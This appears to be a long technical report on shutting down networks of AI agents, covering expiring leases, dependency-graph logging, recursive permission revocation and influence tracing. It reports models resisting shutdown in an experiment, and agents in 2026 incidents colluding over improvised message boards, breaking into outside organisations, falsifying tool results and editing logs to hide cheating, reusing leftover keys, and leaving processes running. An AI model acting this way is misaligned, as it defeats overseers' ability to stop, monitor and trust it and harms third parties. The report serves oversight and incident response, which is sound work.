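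Thornley can answer part of this. He expects competent agents to treat every run length as possible whatever they do, so they would almost never have to choose at random between two definite lengths. But a neutral agent would still refuse to give up anything to run longer, even when its user would have wanted the extra work. A person supervising the agent can decide whether to extend the run, but losing that work is harder to avoid when the agent works alone.

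Thorstad also doubts that the danger justifies this drawback, at least on present arguments. When people urgently ask an agent to stop, continuing is probably more harmful than the agent had estimated, so an agent that cares about human wishes has a reason to comply. He discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models, partway through a set of maths problems, that continuing would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, though Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. Thorstad considers the results limited evidence, since the task was harmless and clearer instructions mostly worked.

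He sets aside the question of whether an agent preserves shutdown as it changes and creates new systems. His point about information applies less well to that question. P learns from a shutdown request that something may be wrong, but W and X don't learn of it unless somebody passes it on, and by then P may have stopped.

### Permissions that expire

A *lease* is a permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent across a network. A server would let a client rely on its copy of a file for a fixed term. If the client crashed or lost contact, the server could wait for the term to end and then safely change the file.

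The same arrangement helps an operator who can't find every subagent. If each agent needs a current lease to use its tools and services, the operator can stop renewing the leases, and even agents it has no record of will lose their permissions. The services have to check the leases themselves, because an agent could ignore its own expiry date and keep running.

When agents can grant leases to other agents, permissions can outlast the original lease. Suppose every lease lasts 10 minutes and each agent can grant a full new lease until its own expires. R1 renews P's lease for the last time at minute 0. P could grant B a lease at minute 10, B could grant V one at minute 20, and V could grant X one at minute 30, so X would keep its permission until minute 40. If no lease may end later than the lease of the agent that granted it, all four expire by minute 10.

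*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes building this rule into an operating system for agents. An agent would have to ask a trusted program, the kernel, to create a subagent. The kernel would give the subagent an identity that expires no later than its parent's, and cancelling the parent's identity would cancel those of all its descendants at once. Expiry is a useful backup because it takes effect even at a service that never receives the cancellation message.

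The kernel would also require a child's permissions to be a strict subset of its parent's, so each child has at least one fewer. If P has five permissions, its children can have at most four, and a descendant four generations down can have at most one. This rule alone limits the number of generations, though a system that divides permissions finely could still allow many.

Zou and colleagues add an explicit limit on depth. A limit of two generations below P would allow A, B, S and V but block W and X. A depth limit would not stop an agent from creating many children. If every agent can start 10 others, three generations can contain 1,110 agents (10 + 100 + 1,000), so an operator also needs to limit the total. An agent can get around both limits by giving work to an existing agent.

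These controls change the calculation at the start of this section without changing P's goals. A subagent whose permissions end with P's can't finish the project, so P's expected value is 4 if it builds one and 5 if it doesn't. The lease has to be short compared with the work, because P still gains by building the subagent if it has more than a 0.2 chance of finishing in the time left on its lease.

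The design works only if agents have no other route to the same models, tools or stored data, and Zou and colleagues specify that they must not keep one. An agent with an old key that a service still accepted would not need a lease. A shared agent such as S needs a separate permission from R2 that does not expire with A's, so the operator has to use the dependency graph to work out which permissions to revoke.

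### What leases cost when the network fails

A service checking a lease can't distinguish between an operator refusing to renew it and a renewal failing to get through. In both cases the lease expires and the agent loses its permissions. A long network failure therefore shuts the agent down without anyone ordering it, possibly in the middle of a task.

With 10-minute leases renewed every 5 minutes, an agent always has at least 5 minutes left when the network fails, so a failure shorter than that won't stop it. A failure of more than 10 minutes stops every agent that needs the network to renew. Longer leases let agents keep running through longer failures, but also for longer after the operator decides to stop them. Shorter leases stop agents sooner but create more traffic, because agents must renew more often. A thousand agents send 200 requests a minute if they renew every 5 minutes and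 12,000 if they renew every 5 seconds.

Expiry also depends on clocks, because a service whose clock runs slow will accept a lease after it should have ended. The renewal system becomes an upstream dependency too, since a fault there can stop every agent at once. If operators automate renewal without checking whether anyone still wants the work, the program will keep a forgotten agent running indefinitely.

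In the worked example, a network failure could even start J if B loses its lease and stops sending its signal. An operator who puts B on a lease should therefore remove J's trigger or make J's permissions expire first.

### Why leases do not bind plain code

A lease restricts only actions that pass through something that checks it. The computer's scheduler starts J at the set time without checking whether R1 still authorises it. If J needs a leased credential to send an email or change a database, it will start and then fail at that step. If J only deletes files on its own computer, under an account with permanent access, the lease has no effect.

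C is harder to stop with a lease, because B needed one to write the code but the payment service doesn't need one to run it. A developer could add an expiry date to C, but anyone able to edit the code could remove it. If the date worked, it might stop the company from taking payments on a day when nobody was ready to replace C.

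## Recording the dependency graph and finding what is missing from it

A lease does not affect a script or piece of code that never has to present it, so an operator can stop J or replace C only if they know it exists. The worked example includes a complete dependency graph, but in a real company somebody has to build the graph from records made while the agents work, then search for whatever those records left out.

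### What to record when an agent starts something

Lu recommends recording the work that each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. When B gives work to V, the agent at a partner company, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | V, task V-31 |
| Parent | B, task B-7 |
| Root | R1 |
| Permissions | Read the test files, write to the results folder, start other agents |
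| Expiry | 18:00 today, when B's own lease ends |
| Host | The partner company's servers, using model endpoint E |
| Reads | B's instructions and the test files |
| Writes | The results folder |
| Time of record | 14:05 today |

The identity and parent entries let the operator follow the chain from P down to V. The root entry shows whose permission the operator should cancel, and the host entry shows who can end V's process, here the partner company. The operator can work out from the permissions and expiry what V could still do and for how long. The read and write entries identify artefacts that may need repair.

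The identity should include a number that nobody reuses, because names can mislead. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the break-in at Hugging Face for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. The agents chose their own names, and the investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a joint project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. Two agents with the same task had names that began with "PHASEONE".

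Each record should describe a task as well as an agent. S works for both R1 and R2, so it needs one record for A's request and another for R2's. When S starts W, the parent entry should name the task that W belongs to, so that an operator can tell whether W is working for R1 or R2.

B's company can't write a record for X, because V starts X on the partner's side. The record for V can show only that V has permission to start other agents, which gives the operator a reason to ask the partner about any agents V has started.

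The harness should write the record before it starts the agent, and refuse to start the agent if the write fails. If the harness starts the agent first, a crash between the two steps leaves an agent running with no record. The drawback is that no new agent can start while the log is unavailable, so the log becomes an upstream dependency of every agent. The harness also has to record when agents stop, or the graph will fill up with agents that no longer exist.

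### Why the edges need different types

Stopping a node affects connected nodes differently depending on the type of edge between them. Upstream dependencies include *hosting*, the computer or service that an agent runs on.

| Edge | Example | If the first node stops | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | B to V | V can keep working | Cancels the permission and has V stopped |
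| Influence | B to C | C stays as it is | Reviews what B wrote |
| Upstream dependency | E to V | V can't work without another model | Decides whether to cut off the service |

Without these edge types, the graph would give wrong answers. A wrote M and S reads M, so a path runs from A to S through the file. With only one type of edge, S would look like A's subagent even if A had never given it any work, and the operator might then cancel the permission that S holds from R2. A graph that recorded only delegation would leave out C, M and F.

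Two nodes can also need more than one edge, as B and J do. If the graph allowed only one, an operator might record the delegation and leave out the trigger.

Influence edges are the hardest to record at the time they form, because whoever publishes an artefact may not know who will use it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a Claude model that published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, during a test. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* points out that the model neither reached those systems nor had any information about them, because they fetched the package themselves.

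A record made at the time could therefore show only that the model had uploaded a package to a public registry. Finding the 15 systems required information from the registry or from the systems themselves. One of them was a security company's malware scanner. The package sent the company's credentials to a place where the model could collect them, and the model used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure. The package began with no permissions but gave the model new ones, so a complete graph would need an edge for that too.

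### Keeping the log out of the agents' reach

An agent that can edit the log can remove itself from the graph. In the Hugging Face case, many agents wanted to hide evidence of cheating from an automated scorer, and they commonly edited log files inside their own containers. The edits did not affect the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, because a separate mechanism had recorded those.

A log kept elsewhere can still contain false entries. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7 per cent), agents had falsified the results of some tool calls before they reached the record. A transcript might show an ordinary command when the agent had run something else. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but could not rule out subtler cases.

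The operator therefore also needs a record from the system where an action takes effect. If B's transcript shows that B changed the payment code, the code repository should have its own entry for the change. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends checking an agent's account of its actions against the receiving system's own logs. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this advice, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

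The receiving system's log needs protection as well. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful deletions in the transcripts they had, but they had none from the agents that gained this access, so some messages may have been deleted before OpenAI made the copy.

Even an honest agent may not remember everything it started, so asking it cannot replace a log. Some of the containers were reset to an earlier state while the agents were working, which erased recent activity from the transcript and the agent's memory. The messages stayed on the board, and one agent noticed some that it had written but did not remember. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board.

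Lu suggests collecting observations through a one-way channel, so that the monitor sends nothing back to the agent and stores its findings where the agent can't read them. Otherwise, the agent might learn what the monitor had noticed and change its behaviour to avoid detection. The agent can still guess that it is being watched, so this makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it.

### What existing records would miss

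Companies already keep some records of where software and data come from. *PROV*, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes how something came to exist by linking things such as files to the activities that used or produced them and to the people or programs responsible. A *software bill of materials* lists the components of a piece of software, usually with their versions and suppliers. Ecosystem Graphs, a project Stanford University researchers launched in 2023, maps publicly known datasets, models and applications and the dependencies among them.

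| Record | What it could cover in the example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| PROV | A asked S to search, B wrote C, F learned from P's outputs | Whether a permission is still valid, and that J will run tonight |
| Software bill of materials | Outside code that C uses | The agents, their delegations, J's schedule and usually B's part in writing C |
| Ecosystem Graphs | The models that E and X use, if they are public, and F if the company released it | The company's private agents, scripts and files |

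PROV comes closest because it can express both delegation and influence. But it describes past events, and planning a shutdown requires knowing what could happen next. A company could add its own fields for permissions, expiry dates and schedules, though a partner's software might not be able to interpret them.

A bill of materials is more useful once an artefact spreads. If other teams copied C into their own products, each product's list should include it. Newer formats can also list models and training data, so a bill of materials could record that F was trained on P's outputs. Ecosystem Graphs would help mostly with public models that many organisations share, and would do little to help an operator find a script on a company server.

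### Searching for what nobody recorded

A company that starts recording everything today will still have agents from before then. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025) reports that AI systems create accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories incident responders use. Saul runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to security incidents. He has seen many such cases, but he gives no figures, and his employer sells cloud services.

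Survey figures on AI agents may not measure this problem. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* cites KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, for a 53 per cent adoption rate among more than 200 senior leaders at large US companies in 2026. That figure measures how many use agents, and a company can use agents without having a list of them.

Several ordinary business records can reveal agents and artefacts that are missing from the graph:

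| Where to look | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's logs | P, A, B and other agents that call E | X, J and C, which don't call E |
| Bills | Rented servers, model use, the training of F | X, if the partner pays for it, and J, if it runs on the company's own computer |
| Issued credentials | Keys that B or J uses | Copies of those keys, and programs that don't need a key |
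| Network records | J contacting a database, B contacting V | V contacting X inside the partner's network |
| Package downloads | Computers that installed code B published | Copies that people passed on in other ways |

How much a log shows depends on how the company set up its accounts. A customer of E's provider normally sees only calls from its own accounts, so V's calls would not appear if V used the partner's account. If P, A and B shared one key, the log would show them as a single caller. An AI specialist interviewed by IT Brew recommends giving each agent its own key, so that the operator can trace unexpected charges to the agent responsible. In the OpenAI case, many workloads shared one credential for the service that the agents turned into a message board.

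A list of keys also omits permissions that come from trust settings. For example, a company can configure one cloud service to accept logins from another. An agent with an account on the second service can then use the first without holding a key for it. The operator has to check these settings separately and remove any that only the agent needed.

Another specialist in the same article recommends auditing an agent's last 60 days of activity before retiring it. That would find J, which runs every night, but could miss a script that runs once a quarter. The scheduler's list of future jobs would show both.

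All these records are hard to combine when they sit on many different systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges drawn from workshops and published research.

How much an operator finds also depends on what it searches for. OpenAI first searched for signs of the attack and gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which held only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then searched for any transcript that mentioned the message board's location, which produced 1,196. Searching for a shared channel can find agents that used the channel but did nothing that looked suspicious by itself. An operator looking for R1's agents could search for everything that had read M or used the same results folder.

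### What responders had to find in 2026

OpenAI had found parts of the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the service failed on 4 July, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and programs that had been added to the service and could run commands. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could do on it.

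OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents had built a new message board by the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. In terms of the graph, responders had dealt with accounts and programs but missed the influence edges between agents. The agents' model had also trained while the earlier board existed, and may have learned there how useful such a board could be. If so, cleaning up the service could not have removed everything the earlier agents left behind.

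The next alert came on 19 July, when agents using a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July, staff reported that all workloads using the main model's family were shut down. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more version of the model, which had been handling little traffic.

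Responders connected these events to Hugging Face through its credentials, which they found among files that agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. Its investigators had also come across the same account at the outside company. Neither company could have established the connection so quickly from its own records alone.

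After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests and found six in which Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. The review began on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, even though the earliest dated from April. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, published a letter to Anthropic that describes the delay as roughly three months. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed the break-in.

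The search itself was therefore fast once somebody had a reason to look. TechRadar gives three more delays from other incidents, shown in the last three rows below:

| Incident | What the delay measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, ending on 13 July | Until OpenAI connected it to its agents | 7 days |
| Claude's earliest break-in, in April | Until Anthropic identified it | About 3 months |
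| False tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police | Until someone detected it | 72 days |
| OpenAI breach in Australia | Until OpenAI notified Australia | 84 days |
| Gemini's breach of three companies in May | Until Google confirmed it | About 4 months |

Such delays matter because companies often delete logs after 90 days, according to the same article. An organisation that learned of a breach after 84 days would have six days to save its earliest evidence, and after four months the logs from the day of the breach would be gone. Saul points out that nobody can recover records such as agents' prompts and decisions if the company never collected them. An operator should therefore suspend log deletion as soon as a search begins and ask partners to do the same.

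### Estimating how much is still missing

An operator can check whether a list of agents is complete by tracing effects back to the agents that caused them. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. In their final set of transcripts, they traced 93 messages to the exact action and six more to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. Because they checked only a sample, unlisted agents could still have written nearly 5 per cent of all the messages.

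One of the messages came from a background process that an agent had set up. The process wrote it about three and a half hours after that agent's transcript ended. The investigators think the end of the transcript is probably missing, but the agent may have stopped and left the process running.

This test measures the share of activity that the list accounts for, which can differ greatly from the share of agents it includes. J might send one email a night in a company that sends thousands. A random sample of emails would probably include none of J's, so the list could pass the test without J on it.

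*Capture-recapture*, a method that ecologists use to count animals, instead estimates the number of items from the overlap between two searches. Suppose a search of bills finds 40 items and a search of network records finds 30, with 24 items in both. The billing search found 24 of the 30 items in the network records, or 80 per cent. If it was equally good at finding everything else, its 40 items are 80 per cent of the total:

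40 ÷ (24 ÷ 30) = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different items, so about 4 remain to be found. With numbers this small, chance alone makes any total from 46 to about 55 plausible.

The calculation assumes that an item found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. This assumption fails when both searches have the same blind spots. Suppose there are another 20 agents that use free accounts and communicate only through a partner's network. Neither search can find them, so the counts of 40, 30 and 24 don't change and the estimate is still 50. The true total is 70, and 24 items remain unfound instead of 4. Deliberate concealment has the same effect, because an agent avoiding discovery has reason to stay out of both kinds of record.

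The estimate can also be too low when every item is findable but some are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 50 busy agents and 50 quiet ones, and two independent searches each find 80 per cent of the busy agents and 20 per cent of the quiet ones. Each search finds 40 + 10 = 50 agents. On average, 32 busy agents and 2 quiet ones appear in both, so the estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74. The searches have found 66 different agents between them, so the estimate implies that about 8 are missing, when the true number is 34. Of those 34, 32 are quiet, like the low-traffic model that OpenAI found six days late.

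The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one search covers the company's own servers and the other mostly covers the partner's, because the overlap will be small. It also happens if one agent appears under two names and the operator counts it twice. When the two searches cover the same servers and the operator has matched the names correctly, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

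Searches that use different kinds of evidence are less likely to share blind spots. Two searches by the same model could agree closely and still miss the same things. Wijk and colleagues used one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of their searches, and ran them over the same transcripts. A search for hidden communication channels missed one that a search for deleted messages found. A search for deception missed the falsified tool results, and a later search for tampering still missed at least one known case. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

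A further search can test the estimate. If the operator expects 4 missing items and the scheduler's list reveals 10 new ones, the estimate was too low and the search should continue. Finding nothing new would be weaker evidence, because an agent that avoided the bills and the network records might not be on the schedule either.

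## Working out which agents to stop

Once an operator has a dependency graph, even an incomplete one, they need to work out which agents the shutdown should stop. In the worked example, R1 withdraws the permission it gave to P, the planning agent, which leaves P, A and B with no authority. S is harder to classify, because A gave it work but R2 authorised it separately. Database designers met the same problem in the 1970s, when they began to let users pass permissions to one another.

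### Recursive revocation in databases

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how System R, a database under development at IBM, handled shared permissions. A user who creates a table can let another user read or change it, and can also let that user pass the permission on. These grants form a graph that starts from the table's creator, much as delegation edges start from a root.

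Anyone who granted a permission can later revoke it. Griffiths and Wade defined the result as the state the system would be in if the user had never made the grant. *Recursive revocation* therefore also removes later grants that depended on that one, and any grants that depended on those.

A user who holds the same permission from an independent source keeps it, but checking that the user has another grant isn't enough. Suppose S authorises W, and W then authorises S. If A and R2 both withdraw their permissions, S still has a grant from W, and W still has one from S. If any remaining grant were enough, both would keep running although no root authorised either of them. Griffiths and Wade's rule avoids this by letting a user keep the permission only if at least one chain of grants leads back to the creator without passing through the person revoking it.

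System R used timestamps to get this result without tracing every path. When a user lost a permission, it cancelled any grants the user had made before receiving the earliest permission they still held. Suppose A authorises S at 10:00, S authorises W at 10:05, and R2 authorises S at 10:10. If A withdraws its permission, S can continue under R2's, but W loses its permission because S granted it before R2 had authorised S.

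Griffiths and Wade also proposed *labelled grants*. Without labels, if S held the same permission from both A and R2, the system would not record which of the two S had passed to W. A could label its grant to S, and S would use the same label when passing the permission to W. If A then revoked its grant, the system would also remove S's grant to W, even if S still held the permission from R2.

### Why the reason for revoking matters

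Recursive revocation is not always the right choice. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* (Cramer and Casini) compares an employee who moves to another post with one who has abused their access. It makes sense to keep the permissions the first employee gave to colleagues but cancel those the second gave. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) adds a revoke operation that does not cascade.

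Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified the possible methods by three choices with two options each, which gives eight methods. Suppose P had also authorised S directly and now revokes that permission:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: W keeps the permission S gave it | Global: W loses it too, unless it has another source |
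| Dominance | Weak: S keeps the permission it has from A | Strong: S loses A's permission too, because A's authority comes from P |
| Resilience | Delete: another agent can authorise S again | Negative: a ban on S overrides new permissions until someone lifts it |

Resilience matters in a shutdown because B, if it were still running, could authorise S again moments after P's revocation. A ban would prevent this, but bans can be hard to calculate. *Resilient delegation revocation with precedence for predecessors is NP-complete* shows this for a version that settles conflicts in favour of whoever comes earlier in the chain. "NP-complete" means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case.

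Small differences in timing can also change who loses access. In an example from Cramer and Casini, a manager authorises two employees, and the first is about to authorise the second as well. The manager then makes a strong, global deletion of the first employee's permission. Under Hagström and colleagues' definitions, the second employee keeps access if the deletion comes first, but loses it if the first employee authorises them just before the deletion, even though the manager never withdrew the second employee's permission. Agents can delegate work within seconds, so an operator should choose a method whose result doesn't depend on such differences.

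### The calculation in VERA

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for graphs of AI agents. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of delegations leads to it from a root. In Hagström and colleagues' terms, this is a weak, global revocation. The agents to stop are:

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*})

*G* is the delegation graph, and *e* is the withdrawn edge. The set reach(*G*) contains every node that a path from a root leads to, and the sign ∖ means "leaving out". So *T* is the set of agents that a root could reach before the withdrawal but that no root can reach afterwards.

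Two searches are enough to work out which agents to stop. The first starts at each root, follows the arrows forwards and marks every node it reaches. The operator then deletes *e* and repeats the search. The agents to stop are those that only the first search marked. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes and edges, and Liu and colleagues' program took about 2 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 nodes.

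Liu and colleagues prove that the list contains exactly those agents for which every path from a root used *e*. If an agent is on the list, the second search did not find it. Every path to it must have used *e*, because any other path would have survived the deletion and the search would have found the agent. Conversely, if every path to an agent used *e*, deleting *e* breaks them all. The first search finds that agent and the second doesn't, so it goes on the list.

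### Applying it to the worked example

With all the delegation edges in place, the first search marks P, A, B, S, W, J, V and X. After the operator removes the edge from R1 to P, nothing leads out of R1, but R2 still leads to S and then to W. The operator should therefore stop P, A, B, J, V and X.

Two simpler methods give different answers. A *cascade* follows the arrows down from P and stops everything it meets, without checking for other parents. An operator might also look only at the agents that its own company runs. The table assumes that S and W run at the first company:

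| Method | What it stops | Over-revocation | Under-revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA, whole graph | P, A, B, J, V, X | None | None |
| Cascade, whole graph | P, A, B, J, S, W, V, X | S, W | None |
| VERA, first company only | P, A, B, J | None | V, X |
| Cascade, first company only | P, A, B, J, S, W | S, W | V, X |

The last method stops six nodes, which is the right number, but it stops two that should keep running and misses two that should stop. Liu and colleagues measure over-revocation and under-revocation by counting nodes, so stopping S by mistake counts the same as missing X. An operator should not weigh these errors equally, because R2 can soon report that S has stopped, while X could keep acting unwatched. A calculation that covers one company is enough only when that company governs every agent, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance.

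The method needs more care when people withdraw several permissions at once. If only A stops giving work to S, no agent has to stop, because R2 still authorises S. If only R2 withdraws, again no agent has to stop, because R1's authority still reaches S through P and A. If both withdraw, S and W lose all authority and should stop. Two teams that each ran the calculation for one withdrawal on the original graph, then combined their lists of agents to stop, would therefore leave S and W running.

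The operator can avoid this by deleting all the withdrawn edges before the second search. The operator can also handle the withdrawals one at a time, as long as each calculation starts from the graph that the previous one left.

A missing edge in the graph can cause either kind of error. If nobody recorded that R2 authorised S, the operator will stop S and W by mistake. If nobody recorded that V started X, the operator will leave X running. Liu and colleagues propose that each agent's organisation sign a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted. Anyone who receives a list of agents to stop could then check that none of them has an unrecorded surviving parent. The signed list does not help if it is false or if news of a withdrawal arrives late.

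### How Liu and colleagues tested it

Liu and colleagues ran workflows in LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, which produced 500 traces containing 2,000 delegations. Eighteen of the combinations came from one customer-support design. At least one agent had more than one parent in 13 of the 25 combinations, and organisations shared an agent in 8.

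They then selected 320 cases in which an agent would lose one parent but keep another. VERA kept the shared agent in every case, while a cascade always stopped it. This result follows from how the two methods work, so it shows that the program does what Liu and colleagues intended, but not that their rule is right for a shutdown. The repeated runs were deterministic, so probably only 16 of the 320 cases are distinct.

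A wider test covered 1,960 withdrawals, including many that did not involve a shared agent. A cascade through the whole graph identified exactly the right agents to stop in 35.7 per cent of cases. A cascade confined to one organisation did so in 49.0 per cent, but it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where agents outside that organisation needed to be stopped.

Liu and colleagues used random graphs to test what happens when operators add together the results of withdrawing each edge separately. They generated 200 graphs of 80 nodes, in which many nodes had more than one parent, and withdrew between two and four edges at a time. Adding the separate results missed at least one node in about 21 per cent of 39,991 such withdrawals. The average number missed was only 0.24, and the largest was 5. In other generated graphs, a cascade wrongly stopped between 5.9 and 79.7 nodes on average,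 depending on the size and density of the graph.

The percentages from generated graphs depend on how Liu and colleagues built the graphs, and they call these tests "stress tests, not prevalence estimates". They also extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications written by other people, and 31 of the graphs contained a node with more than one parent. But these graphs show the order in which a program's steps can run, which may differ from who authorised whom. Most contained loops, so they could test their method on only 18. The work is a preprint and does not establish how often real companies would face the problem.

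### Separating the tasks of a shared agent

Under VERA, S and W keep their authority in the example, but they shouldn't necessarily carry on exactly as before, because S may still be working on A's request. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem for a worker shared by two roots. Deleting the worker would interrupt valid work. Letting it continue unchanged could let it keep using authority from the root that withdrew, because its permission from the other root would hide this.

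The proposed solution is to record which root's authority each piece of work actually relies on. Work that relied on R1 could continue only after a new check showed that R2's authority alone was enough for it. The check would have to cover the same operation, so that S could not use it to gain wider permissions.

If the records list S's two tasks separately, an operator can get much of this benefit by treating each task as its own node. When R1 withdraws, VERA's calculation then lists A's task to be stopped, but not R2's. If S started W to help with A's request, the list also includes W, which would have kept running under the original graph.

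The timestamps in Griffiths and Wade's method can help when nobody recorded which task W belongs to. In the earlier example, S started W five minutes before R2 authorised S, so W must have begun as part of A's work. VERA's formula would keep W, because it depends only on whether a path exists, not on when each edge formed. If R2 had authorised S before S started W, the times would not show which task W belonged to.

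### When valid authority is not enough

The calculation keeps an agent running if it has one valid path from a root. This would be wrong for a permission that needs several roots to agree, and it could be wrong if the shutdown is for safety. Suppose R1 is stopping P because A had been following malicious instructions from a website. VERA leaves S running because R2 has withdrawn nothing, but S has read M, the memory file that A wrote, and M may contain those instructions.

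Griffiths and Wade deliberately left this kind of problem aside, and did not try to stop an authorised user from copying information into a table that other people could read. They did delete *views*, which show current data from a table, if the person who defined the view lost all permissions on the underlying table. That works because the database records what each view is built on. But S could keep what it learned from M even if it lost access to the file.

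*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that harmful content can spread between agents through messages, shared memory and shared files. In one study it covers, researchers gave agents misaligned goals through their initial instructions and then switched off the agents' memory feature. Some agents still passed the goals on through shared files. Because the researchers set the goals deliberately, the study shows that agents can spread goals this way, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

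Zou and colleagues describe how such content could lead to a harmful action. An attacker hides an instruction in a code comment. A reviewing agent summarises the comment and stores the summary, and a second agent later trusts it and releases malicious code. Cancelling the reviewing agent's permissions would not remove the summary, and the second agent might have every permission it needs to release code.

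### What following influence would add

An operator could instead start from P and follow every edge along which one node's output affects another. This includes delegation edges, since an agent's instructions affect the agent that receives them. The resulting list contains the six nodes that VERA stops, plus S, W, C, M and F. It leaves out only the roots and the two providers' models.

Following influence finds things that VERA can't, including C, which runs under the payment service's own authority. But it can also find many things that don't need to stop. S may have opened M only to look up a date, and an operator who treated every read as dangerous could end up stopping most of the company's agents.

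Showing that one agent influenced another is harder than tracing a permission. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that analyzes logs after agents have acted. It graphs where information came from, including information that agents stored and retrieved later. It then looks for a source's wording or meaning in the agent's action. If it finds neither, it removes the source from the record and tests whether the agent would have taken the same action. This test can detect that a web page changed an agent's choice of tool even when none of the page's text appears in the result.

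Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, and the source really had influenced the action in 200 of them. They compared it with FIDES, a tool that relies mainly on whether a path connects the source to the action:

| Tool | Influences found, out of 200 | Influences missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 108 | 92 | 106 |
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 13 | 16 |

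About half of FIDES's 214 alarms were false, compared with 8 per cent of NeuroTaint's 203. An operator who stopped every agent connected by a path might therefore stop many by mistake and still miss some that mattered. However, Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint is designed to detect. On two existing benchmarks, which label unsafe actions instead of influence, the tools scored almost the same. The nearest case to S reading M is Mem0, a memory system for agents, where NeuroTaint missed 3 of 10 influences, a larger share than on any other framework.

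NeuroTaint needs a full log of what each agent read and did, and memory files often lose this information. Many agents use a language model to condense their history into short notes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a note can lose the record of where its content came from and then seem more trustworthy than its source. For example, A might copy a claim from an unknown website, and it might later appear in M as a fact about a supplier. The paper proposes storing the source, trust level and change history with each memory, so that rewriting a claim can't raise its trust level. An operator could also use this record to find which notes in M came from A.

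### Choosing between authority and influence

The reason for the shutdown determines which edges the operator should follow. If a project has ended or its budget has run out, the only problem is that R1 no longer authorises the work, so the operator should follow delegation edges. If an agent has been spreading false or dangerous information, the operator should follow influence edges as well, because the agent's permissions don't reliably show what it has affected. If the fault is in the model itself, the operator should follow the upstream dependency edges, because every agent that calls the model may have the same fault, regardless of who authorised the agent.

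| Reason for the shutdown | Where to look | What happens to S |
|---|---|---|
| R1's project has ended | Delegation from R1 | Ends A's task and continues R2's |
| Someone stole R1's credentials | Delegation from R1, and influence since the theft | Ends A's task; pauses if it has read anything A wrote since the theft |
| A followed malicious instructions | Influence from A, starting when A read them | Pauses while the operator checks what it read |
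| The model behind E is unsafe | Everything that calls E, and influence from those agents | Stops until it has a safe model |

In the attack on Hugging Face, agents coordinated through a message board. An operator who started from one agent and followed only the work it had delegated would have missed other agents that had read its messages.

The two kinds of edge should also lead to different actions. An agent that has lost all its authority has no right to continue, so the operator can stop it without proving it would do harm. An influence edge means only that something harmful may have reached an agent. R2 still has a right to the work S is doing for it, so pausing S is usually more reasonable than stopping it permanently.

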